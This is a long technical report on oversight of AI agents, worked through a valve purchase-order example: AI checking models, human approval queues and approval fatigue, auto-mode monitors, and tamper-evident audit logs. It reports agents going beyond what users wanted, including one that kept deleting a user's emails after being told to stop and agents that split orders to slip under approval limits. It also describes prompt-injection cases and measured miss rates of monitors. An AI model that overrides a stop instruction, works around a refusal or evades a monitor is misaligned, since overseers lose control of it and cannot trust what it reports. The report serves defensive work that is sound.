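A harness can reuse an earlier decision instead of repeating a check. ElephantBroker returns a stored decision in under five milliseconds when the same tool call has come up before, and otherwise runs all its checks. This is safe for a rule that depends only on the request, such as a ban on a certain supplier. For other rules, it has the same weakness as caching tool results, because a stored "allow" could let through a second order for the same 400 valves.

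AgentBouncer stores the model's decisions until the end of the run. The model can also extend a permission from one file to its folder, and the agent may then use everything in that folder without another check. This saves many calls to the model, but a mistaken permission then covers more files.

### False alarms over a long run

Even at a false alarm rate of 1.2% per call, wrong blocks add up over a run, as delays do. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in n calls is 1 − 0.988ⁿ, which is about 3.6% for the valve order's three tool calls and about 45% for a run of 50.

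Even this estimate is uncertain, because 1.2% of 500 calls is only six calls. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 2.6% per call, so the chance for the 50-call run could be anywhere from roughly 24% to 73%.

False alarms, like slow steps, probably cluster. If a fixed rule wrongly rejects one supplier's delivery notes, it will do so for every order from that supplier, so repeating the request does not help. The rule's owner can at least find the cause and correct it once.

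Most blocks may be wrong even when the check is good. Suppose one call in 1,000 breaks a rule and the check catches every such call. At Aegis's rate of wrong blocks, 1,000 calls would produce about 12 wrong blocks and one correct one. People reviewing the blocked calls would find that about 92% were fine, and might start approving blocked calls without much thought.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. The task fails if the harness ends the run, whereas a buyer loses a few minutes if it escalates. AgentBouncer denies only the suspicious system call, which fails as though the program lacked permission, and the rest of the tool's work continues. In tests without attacks, the agent completed 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, so the occasional wrong denial had no visible effect on its success.

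### Choosing the threshold

Checking a rule such as "price at most €12" gives a definite result, but that result can be wrong for the company, for instance when the check rejects an offer of €12.05 that includes free delivery. Other checks estimate how likely an action is to be harmful, and the company has to choose the probability at which they block it. A lower threshold stops more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones.

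Zheng and colleagues tested two similarly small models that erred in opposite directions. One, trained to check agents, recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. The other, a general-purpose model, recognised 98.9% of safe actions but missed more than three quarters of the unsafe ones. The first would flag too many legitimate purchases for a purchasing department to keep using it, and the second would offer little protection.

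Zheng and colleagues adjusted this balance in training by giving more weight to whichever kind of action StepGuard was judging less accurately. On AgentDojo, this raised the share of completed tasks from 85.3% to 90.7%, but also raised the attack success rate from 0.9% to 1.2%. The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes harmful requests from the user. StepGuard reduced the score for harmful behaviour there from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

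Besanson suggests choosing the threshold that minimises the total expected cost of wrong blocks, missed violations and escalations. Suppose a wrong block takes €10 of a buyer's time and an undetected bad order costs €2,000. A stricter threshold that wrongly blocks 200 more orders in every 10,000 costs an extra €2,000, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than one additional bad order in those 10,000. But few companies will know their rate of bad orders that precisely, especially when an attacker can change it.

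Agent-Sentry allows an action if the estimated probability of harm is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and examines it further in between. These thresholds divide the range into thirds, so a company could probably find ones that better suit its own costs.

### Whether a second model should judge the first

Besanson argues that a check should take about as long as a tool call, and never as long as a call to the agent's model. By this standard, asking another language model whether an action is acceptable is "structurally suspect". The extra call doubles the latency of each step, and the second model is as unpredictable as the one it is supposed to control. Where applying a rule requires some understanding of language, Besanson would train a classifier or write a fixed rule in advance.

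How much time the checks add depends on the size of the second model. StepGuard is small and took up only 7.24% of task time while examining every call. AgentBouncer made the average task about 80% longer, which is closer to what Besanson warned about. Joos and Pradel consider this acceptable for coding agents that work without someone waiting for each reply.

The argument about unpredictability has some support. Zheng and colleagues found that checking models gave less consistent verdicts on the kind of action they judged less accurately. But when they ran their accuracy tests three times with random choice switched off, the scores varied by less than one percentage point, so a checking model can be fairly consistent and still be wrong.

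Layered designs address both objections by using a model only when other methods have not produced a decision. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the system first uses the task and the list of tools to infer what the agent should need. Ordinary code then compares each call with this plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that do not fit.

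Agent-Sentry goes through up to three stages:

1. A trained classifier looks at the sequence of tools and at where each value came from, such as the user's request or an outsider's email. It does not interpret the text, so an instruction hidden there cannot persuade it.
2. If the result is unclear, ordinary code checks whether sensitive values, such as an account number, have appeared in earlier legitimate runs or come from a trusted source.
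3. If that does not settle it, a language model compares the action with the user's request and short, marked excerpts from the outside material.

The classifier handled 96.1% of decisions, the list of known values 0.8% and the model 3.1%. The model takes about 1.2 seconds, but it is used for so few actions that the average delay is 0.073 seconds per run.

This depends on having a good classifier. When Sequeira and Iqbal replaced it with rules built from hand-written tests, 31.0% of cases went to the model, ten times as many as with the classifier. The share of harmless runs allowed fell from 96.4% to 89.3%, and the share of attacks blocked fell from 96.8% to 95.3%. The classifier needs many examples of an agent's normal work, which a company with a new agent does not yet have.

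To show what the model adds, Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The account number in the file is new, so neither the pattern nor the list of known values shows whether the payment is legitimate. The model can check that the user asked for the payment, and can detect a line added at the end of the file that tells the agent to use another account. It would probably miss a forged invoice whose text contains nothing suspicious.

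In the validate_patch attack, one rule-based defence allowed the malicious tool and refused seven harmless calls in the same run. AgentBouncer's model was given both the task and the attempted file deletion, so it could deny the deletion and let the agent finish. However, AgentBouncer's advantage came partly from checking system calls, and a fixed ban on deleting that file would also have worked if someone had thought of it. About 36 of the 340 attacks still succeeded against AgentBouncer.

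Besanson offers no experiment to counter these results. The SARC simulation tests rules about amounts and suppliers, which ordinary code can apply exactly, and does not compare them with a model's judgement. The studies of layered systems provide evidence that a model can be useful as a later stage, but only on benchmarks and prepared attacks. Zheng and colleagues note that their tests do not fully cover attackers who adapt to the checking model.

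The purchase-order agent might also benefit less than the averages suggest. Agent-Sentry did worse for its shopping and software-project agents, allowing 92% to 94% of harmless runs and blocking 90% to 96% of attacks. Like the purchase-order agent, these agents often have good reason to use details from outsiders' text.

The valve company hardly needs a model to check the order itself, because the supplier, part, quantity and price are in separate fields. But in the agent's replies to suppliers, a rule that searches for "12" to protect the price ceiling would block a message about delivery on 12 June and miss "twelve euros". A model could classify both correctly, and an extra second matters little in an email. The company could let the model hold a suspicious reply for a buyer, but not override the price limit.

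## Human approval and its limits

Holding the valve order until a buyer approves it is only one way for people to control an agent. For the purchase-order agent, the main ways look like this:

| Form of control | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | A buyer confirms all three tool calls in every run | At 100 orders a day, 300 requests |
| Approving risky actions | Only orders above €4,000 wait for a buyer | Two orders of €2,360 need no approval |
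| Reviewing samples afterwards | A buyer checks 50 of the month's 1,000 orders | The orders have already gone out |
| Interrupting | A buyer watches and stops the run if something looks wrong | The run takes 28 seconds |

Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers also do some of this work in advance, by restricting a coding agent or planning the task with it.

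*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which actions need approval, based on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

Samples are useful for estimating how often an agent errs, but they are poor at finding particular errors. If five of a month's 1,000 orders are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 23% chance of including any of them.

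Relying on a person to interrupt an agent adds no delay until something goes wrong, but it works only if someone is watching and the agent obeys. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

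### Approval as a queue

Approval requests wait in a queue, like customers at a bank. Besanson uses a standard formula for the average wait W before a reviewer starts on a request:

W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many requests each can handle per hour, λ is how many requests arrive per hour, and P, which can be calculated from the other three, is the probability that a new request has to wait.

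Suppose three buyers each need four minutes per request, so together they can handle 45 an hour. If 30 arrive in an hour, the probability that a request has to wait, P, is 0.44, and the average wait is 0.44/15 of an hour, or about 1.8 minutes. If 42 arrive, P rises to 0.88, spare capacity falls from 15 requests an hour to three, and the average wait is about 17.5 minutes. So 40% more requests make the wait about ten times as long. At 45 or more an hour, the wait keeps growing.

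| Requests per hour | Buyers | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 | 1.8 minutes |
| 42 | 3 | 17.5 minutes |
| 42 | 4 | 1.4 minutes |
| 21 | 3 | 0.5 minutes |

The last two rows are consistent with Besanson's advice that halving escalations can help an overloaded queue more than adding staff. One way to reduce escalations is to put the rules in the model's instructions. Setting the €4,000 limit therefore also determines how many buyers the company needs.

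The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average and that the reviewers have no other work. Suppliers' emails probably come in bursts, and buyers have meetings, so real waits are likely to be longer.

### When nobody answers in time

Besanson considers approval too late if the average wait is longer than the reversibility window, after which undoing the action costs more. Besanson calls escalation without a time limit "deferred autonomy".

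In Besanson's worked example, which interprets the EU's rules on human oversight, the harness holds every purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds. If no decision arrives by then, it refuses the order. The company chooses both numbers with its lawyers and the purchasing department.

With three buyers and 42 such orders an hour, the average wait of 17.5 minutes is well over the ten-minute limit. However, expired orders leave the queue, which shortens it. On the formula's assumptions, about 7% of orders, or roughly three an hour, would expire before a buyer opened them. At 30 orders an hour, about 1% would, even though the average wait is under two minutes. Some more would expire while a buyer was reading them, because the ten minutes also cover the decision.

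Refusing an order by default when reviewers respond too slowly can cost the company money. If the valve order expires and the supplier's price lapses at noon, buying the valves elsewhere at the €12 ceiling costs €80 more. If the factory runs out of valves, the loss could be far larger. In SARC, the agent can plan again after a buyer refuses an order, but a timeout ends the whole run, so somebody has to notice the expired order and restart it.

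Approval by default would avoid these losses, but it would suspend the rule when reviewers are busiest. An attacker could send a fraudulent quotation in the evening and wait for the default approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause when nobody responds. A reviewer can then still decide late, but the quoted price may lapse in the meantime.

A ten-minute limit is needlessly strict for the valve order. The harness sends nothing while it holds the order, so it can wait as long as the offer lasts. If the email arrives at nine and the price holds until noon, the harness could wait almost three hours before refusing. Basing the limit on each order's deadline would lose fewer good orders than using one fixed limit.

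### Whether people read what they approve

The queue formula treats four minutes per request as fixed. Real reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less.

This seems to have happened at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers for 28 months. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and automatic review took over much of the rest. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote as many commented reviews as before but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

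The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the reduced review did not cause a sudden collapse in quality. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects and problems that appear only during maintenance.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high acceptance rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review requests, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

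In a more informative experiment, described in the second article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known in the field as approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a buyer spending the company's money may well be more careful. But the decline within a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, which were the same throughout.

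People also miss errors when they have time to check the work and believe they have checked it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

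A visible failure made participants more alert, though apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a company that plants wrong orders to keep its buyers attentive would have to do so very often.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests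 that repeated approval comes from habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. Both explanations may be true. The difference may also arise because people who disliked unsupervised agents stopped using the product before their 750th session.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped people find hidden defects, but experience with agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. A purchasing department that buys valves would probably do better to have someone who knows valves handle approvals, rather than someone experienced with the agent.

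### Replacing requests with automatic decisions

In auto mode, Claude Code sends most of its risky actions to a second model instead of the user. This model allows or blocks each one. After a block, the agent tries a different approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If nobody is available, the run ends.

In Anthropic's first tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

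Few people seem to do that. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they saw. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and extended it to most of its apps in October.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

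It would be reasonable to expect people to read more carefully if they receive fewer requests. Yan's experiment offers no sign of this. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for:

| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
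| A model, which passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the person wrote beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, so every one that went ahead in the second group did so because a participant approved it. In the third group, participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

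Users might have welcomed some of these actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Excluding the call, that group still approved about a third of the others. Eighteen actions are also too few to show much fatigue, so a longer test might favour designs with fewer requests.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely influence. A purchasing department can avoid this choice where exact rules about amounts and suppliers apply.

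### What a reviewer needs to see

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests for single actions. Unlike single commands, plans invite changes, but they also give the user more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

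*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). In one case, the agent asked permission to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

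*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approvers sometimes need information that is not in the action itself. A buyer who sees an order for 200 valves at €2,360 has no reason to object unless the request also shows that the agent already ordered 200 from the same supplier an hour ago.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an approval request summarise the action plainly, show how easily it can be undone, give the agent's reasons, offer a choice to approve, reject or modify it, and state what happens if no one answers. For the valve order, the summary could include the supplier, quantity, price and ceiling, competing offers and other recent orders.

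Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic check, because a persuasive one can cause the check to make a bad decision. A buyer may be just as easy to persuade, so it is safer for the harness to fill in the facts from the company's records and label the agent's explanation as coming from the agent.

A refusal should also include a reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected to the method but unwelcome if they objected to the goal. An agent told only that a buyer refused an order for 400 valves may try to order them elsewhere.

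### How much review an agent needs

A company could reduce its queue safely if it knew which of the agent's results were likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 systems on clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also states its confidence as a percentage. The method has four steps:

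1. Each system answers 750 cases whose correct answers are known.
2. On half the cases, the researchers choose a confidence threshold. Answers below it go to a person. They pick the threshold that needs the least review while reaching the target plus a margin of five percentage points.
3. They apply the same threshold to the other half.
4. The system qualifies if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability there still meets the target.

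The reliability R of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = (1 − e) × a + e × h

where e is the share of cases sent to review, a is the accuracy of the answers accepted without it, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy on their own needed quite different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%:

| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
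| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with no review (first half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest review success at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4.

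The difference matters most when reviewers are already busy. If an agent handles 107 cases an hour, a review rate of 39.2% sends 42 an hour to the three reviewers in the earlier example, and each case would wait about 17 minutes. At 29.6%, they would receive 32 an hour, and each would wait just over two minutes.

Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, because some state only a few confidence levels, which allows only a few thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%, although they were equally accurate alone and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was correct. Qwen needed more review because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more convincing, since it had less review and higher estimated reliability.

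Chatrath and colleagues had nobody review the cases, which is the largest gap in their method. Instead, they assumed that a reviewer would be correct in 90% of cases, however difficult the cases were. Under that assumption, no system can exceed 90% reliability, and at a reliability target of 85% every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

The studies of real reviewers give reason to doubt that 90% of answers would be correct after review. If the agents were about as accurate in the second half as in the first, roughly 65% of the answers GPT-5.4 sent to review and 46% of Sonnet 5's were already correct. If reviewers approved everything, those rates would not improve, and neither system would qualify. To qualify, reviewers would have to correct between 40% and 45% of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. To reach 90%, they would have to correct 72% of GPT-5.4's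 wrong answers and 82% of Sonnet 5's. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of hidden defects, although in a very different task.

The published test also covers only one kind of work, counts every error as equally serious, and places review after the agent has finished. Review at that stage would suit drafted purchase orders, but not an agent that emails suppliers as it works. Stated confidence is also a risky signal when an agent reads outsiders' text, because a hidden instruction could make the model report 100% confidence. The valve company could still run the same procedure on past orders if it also measured h by giving its buyers drafts with known errors and counting how many they corrected.

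## What an audit trail must record

A dispute about the valve order may begin months after the valves arrive. Suppose the auditor asks about the rival offer of €11.50 per valve, which would have saved €120. The auditor then learns that the buyer named in the log denies approving the purchase. Nobody remembers the morning of the order, so the auditor has only the records.

### Five conditions for a usable record

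In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an action:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the valve order's record could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows an order but not the quantity or price |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier request that a check refused |
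| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It omits who approved the order |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names an account that three programs share |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Anyone in the IT team can edit it |

Each condition can fail while the other four hold. For the first condition, Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that are preserved. A log that lists every tool call but none of the quantities scores perfectly on actions and badly on details.

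An audit trail should record the context of each action, because a harmless-looking action can be the last step in an attempt to get around a rule. If a buyer refuses an order and the agent splits it in two, each half looks like an ordinary purchase below €4,000. Only the record of the refused request reveals the workaround. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate phases. If the log shows no approval, either nobody approved the order or the harness may have failed to record it.

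Responsibility usually runs along a chain, from a person through one or more agents to a tool. Aegis, the checking tool from the same research group, records which agent made a call but only part of the chain that led to it. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system against all five conditions, and they do not say how high a company should set the threshold for each.

### How one missing field can prevent a verdict

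When an auditor applies a rule to a record, the result can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about the third result. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and S the set of steps whose records could help to decide it. Then:

if some field f in F is missing from the record of every step in S, the rule is undecidable

Checking the €4,000 rule requires the order's total and the approver's identity. If the harness doesn't record the approver, an auditor cannot tell whether any order above the limit complied, whatever else the log contains. The auditor can still check orders below €4,000, since these need no approver. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice because one omission in a log's design affects every later order above the limit.

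Here are two possible log entries for the valve order:

| Field | Thin entry | Sufficient entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 10:58 | 10:58:04 |
| Software | Purchasing agent | Purchase-order agent 2.4, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Action | Create order | Create order: 400 valves at €11.80, supplier 2081 |
| Basis | None | References to the supplier's email and the factory's request |
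| Rule | None | Purchasing policy, version 3; escalated because the total exceeds €4,000 |
| Approval | "Approved" | Grant 812, which the buyer approved at 10:57:50 for this supplier, quantity and price |
| Result | Success | Order 7731 in the ordering system |

The approval field makes the biggest difference. A grant is a permission that the authorisation server issues and records separately, so the auditor can look it up there. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email but the server held no grant for it. The email therefore broke the firm's policy, which required a grant. The log shows only that the chat window recorded a confirmation under the user's account, not whether the user meant to send the email. A tick in the valve company's approval box is similarly weak evidence.

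If the server has lost its log for that hour, the right verdict is "undecidable", because the grant may have existed. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Companies also make claims about all their orders, such as "a buyer approves every order above €4,000". Zhao considers such a claim auditable only if, before anyone looks at the records, the company specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The valve company could claim that every order above €4,000 that the agent created in March had a prior grant from a buyer under version 3 of the policy. One order without a grant would disprove this, as long as the server's log is complete. Proving it requires evidence that the records include every such order.

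Even the sufficient entry does not explain why the agent passed over the cheaper offer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also separates what influenced a decision from what justifies it. A full trace can show that the €11.50 offer was in the model's input when it requested the order. To establish a reason, the company would need firmer evidence, such as the record of a comparison of offers run in ordinary code.

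### Protecting the record from later changes

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What someone could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | None | Edit or delete any entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries | Alter the text of an entry, since no fingerprint would reveal it |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one | Recalculate the whole chain after a change |
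| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify a digital signature on the entries | Sign false entries, with access to the signing key |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Any change to the text gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. Ojewale and colleagues calculate the fingerprint of each entry from its content and the previous fingerprint:

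hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word "GENESIS". A chain for the valve order could look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of real ones, which have 64:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Buyer approves 400 valves at €11.80 | GENESIS | 3f9a |
| 2 | Agent requests the order | 3f9a | b210 |
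| 3 | Ordering system returns order 7731 | b210 | 77ce |

Suppose someone changes the price in entry 1 to €11.50 to hide the more expensive purchase. A program that recalculates the chain, as *AuditWeave* (2026) describes, gets a fingerprint other than 3f9a and reports entry 1 as altered. If the person also replaces that fingerprint, entry 2 no longer matches. But someone who can write to the whole file can make the chain consistent again by recalculating all three fingerprints. An auditor can detect this only with a checkpoint, which is an outsider's copy of a fingerprint such as 77ce.

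An audit trail also needs a checkpoint to detect entries deleted from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain therefore can't detect the deletion on its own, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain. The system groups log entries into batches, combines each batch's fingerprints in pairs until one remains, and links that fingerprint to the previous batch's. An auditor can then verify one entry in a batch of 1,024 using about ten other fingerprints, without seeing the rest of the log. Only the fingerprint that links the batches becomes public.

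### Confidential text and the duty to delete

A log that contains suppliers' emails and prices is a security risk, and keeping it permanently conflicts with duties to delete personal data. If a supplier's employee asks the company to erase an email whose text is in a log entry, erasing that text breaks the chain that links the entries.

*Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by chaining small records that contain a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. The company can keep the email in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and delete it there without affecting the chain. The auditor can then no longer read the email, but if the supplier has kept an exact copy, the auditor can still use the fingerprint to confirm that it matches the one the agent received. The separate store has to be kept as long as the log, because a lost text cannot be restored from its fingerprint.

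An ordinary fingerprint does not hide a short value. There are only 10,000 prices from €0.01 to €100.00, so anyone with the log can calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. A keyed fingerprint also depends on a secret key, which prevents this guessing unless the key is stolen. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed fingerprints for identifiers. They are less useful for prices, because an auditor with the key can test whether two prices are the same but cannot tell directly from a fingerprint whether a price was below €12.

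A retention limit, such as deleting texts after a year, reduces how much a thief can steal but leaves later disputes without evidence. For agents with long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists, since otherwise nobody can trace the memory to its source. To delete a supplier's email, the valve company may therefore also have to delete what the agent learned from it.

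The company could also record less. It could use Nian and colleagues' proposition to identify the fields its rules require, and leave out the rest. But the auditor's question about the €11.50 offer doesn't come from any of those rules, so a log with only the required fields might not contain the answer. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptions of events rather than full text where possible, and recording who reads the log, because the log could also be used to watch employees. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which of these privacy measures would leave enough detail for an audit.

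### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects what the harness wrote, but the harness may have left something out or written something false. Zhao proves that no reading of the log alone can rule out an omission. For example, a log might show two approved orders that an agent created in March. Those may be the only orders, or the agent may have created a third without approval that the harness left out. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict. Whether it concludes that every order had approval or that some order lacked it, it will be wrong in one of the cases. Signatures do not help, because leaving out the third order changes none of the signed entries.

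In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with a real coding agent. They altered its harness to leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The same thing can happen without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in an incomplete record showed that anything was missing. Across all the unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 of 365 would have misled a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

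Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and tested whether AI models and people could detect the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

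The method that worked used a second record, which the test environment kept outside the harness. This record logged what passed between the harness and the model, and a program compared it with the harness's own record. The program classed events missing from the harness's record as omissions and events found only there as inventions. On a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed every rule beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

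The valve company's ordering system already keeps its own record of orders. Comparing that record with the agent's log each night would reveal any order missing from the log. But the agent shares its account, so another program might have placed the order. Similarly, in Zhao's case, a mail server showed four emails while the agent's signed log showed three, and the sender of the fourth was unknown because the account was shared. This check would be far more useful if the agent had its own identity.

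Zhao's proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. If the same IT administrator can edit both the agent's log and the ordering system, the comparison proves much less.

### What the common tracing standard leaves out

A company can base its log on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace consists of spans, each describing one timed operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common field names for agents, so different tools can read each other's traces.

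When an agent starts work, the span must record the type of operation and the model's provider. It should also include the agent's name and version, the conversation ID and the requested model if these are available to the harness. Token counts are recommended. Instructions and messages are recorded only if the company turns this on. This protects confidential text, but a default trace may omit both the supplier's email and the rules the model received.

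The conventions were also still in development in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026). Existing tools are supposed to keep using their older version of the conventions by default, so two agents in one company may use different field names. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, had reached its final draft by September.

Shah and Kathrotia note that the conventions have no fields for how far the company trusts a text's source, what a summary left out, where a stored memory came from or how many times the agent has used an approval. A company can add these fields to its own spans, but other tools may not be able to interpret them.

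### Failures between the recorded steps

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording an agent's work differently. Ordinary traces concentrate on model calls and tool calls. But the harness also moves text between the model's input, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world, and many failures occur during these transfers. In purchasing, they could look like this:

| Transfer | Possible failure | What to record |
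| --- | --- | --- |
| Text enters the model's input | A supplier's hidden instruction passes for a company rule | Its source, trust label and fingerprint |
| The harness summarises the history | A buyer's instruction to wait for samples disappears | The instructions before and after, and a pointer to the full text |
| The harness stores a memory | A supplier's claim about new bank details becomes a fact | The source and how much authority it has |
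| The harness restores an earlier state | An old approval authorises a second order | How often the agent has used the approval, and which state came back |

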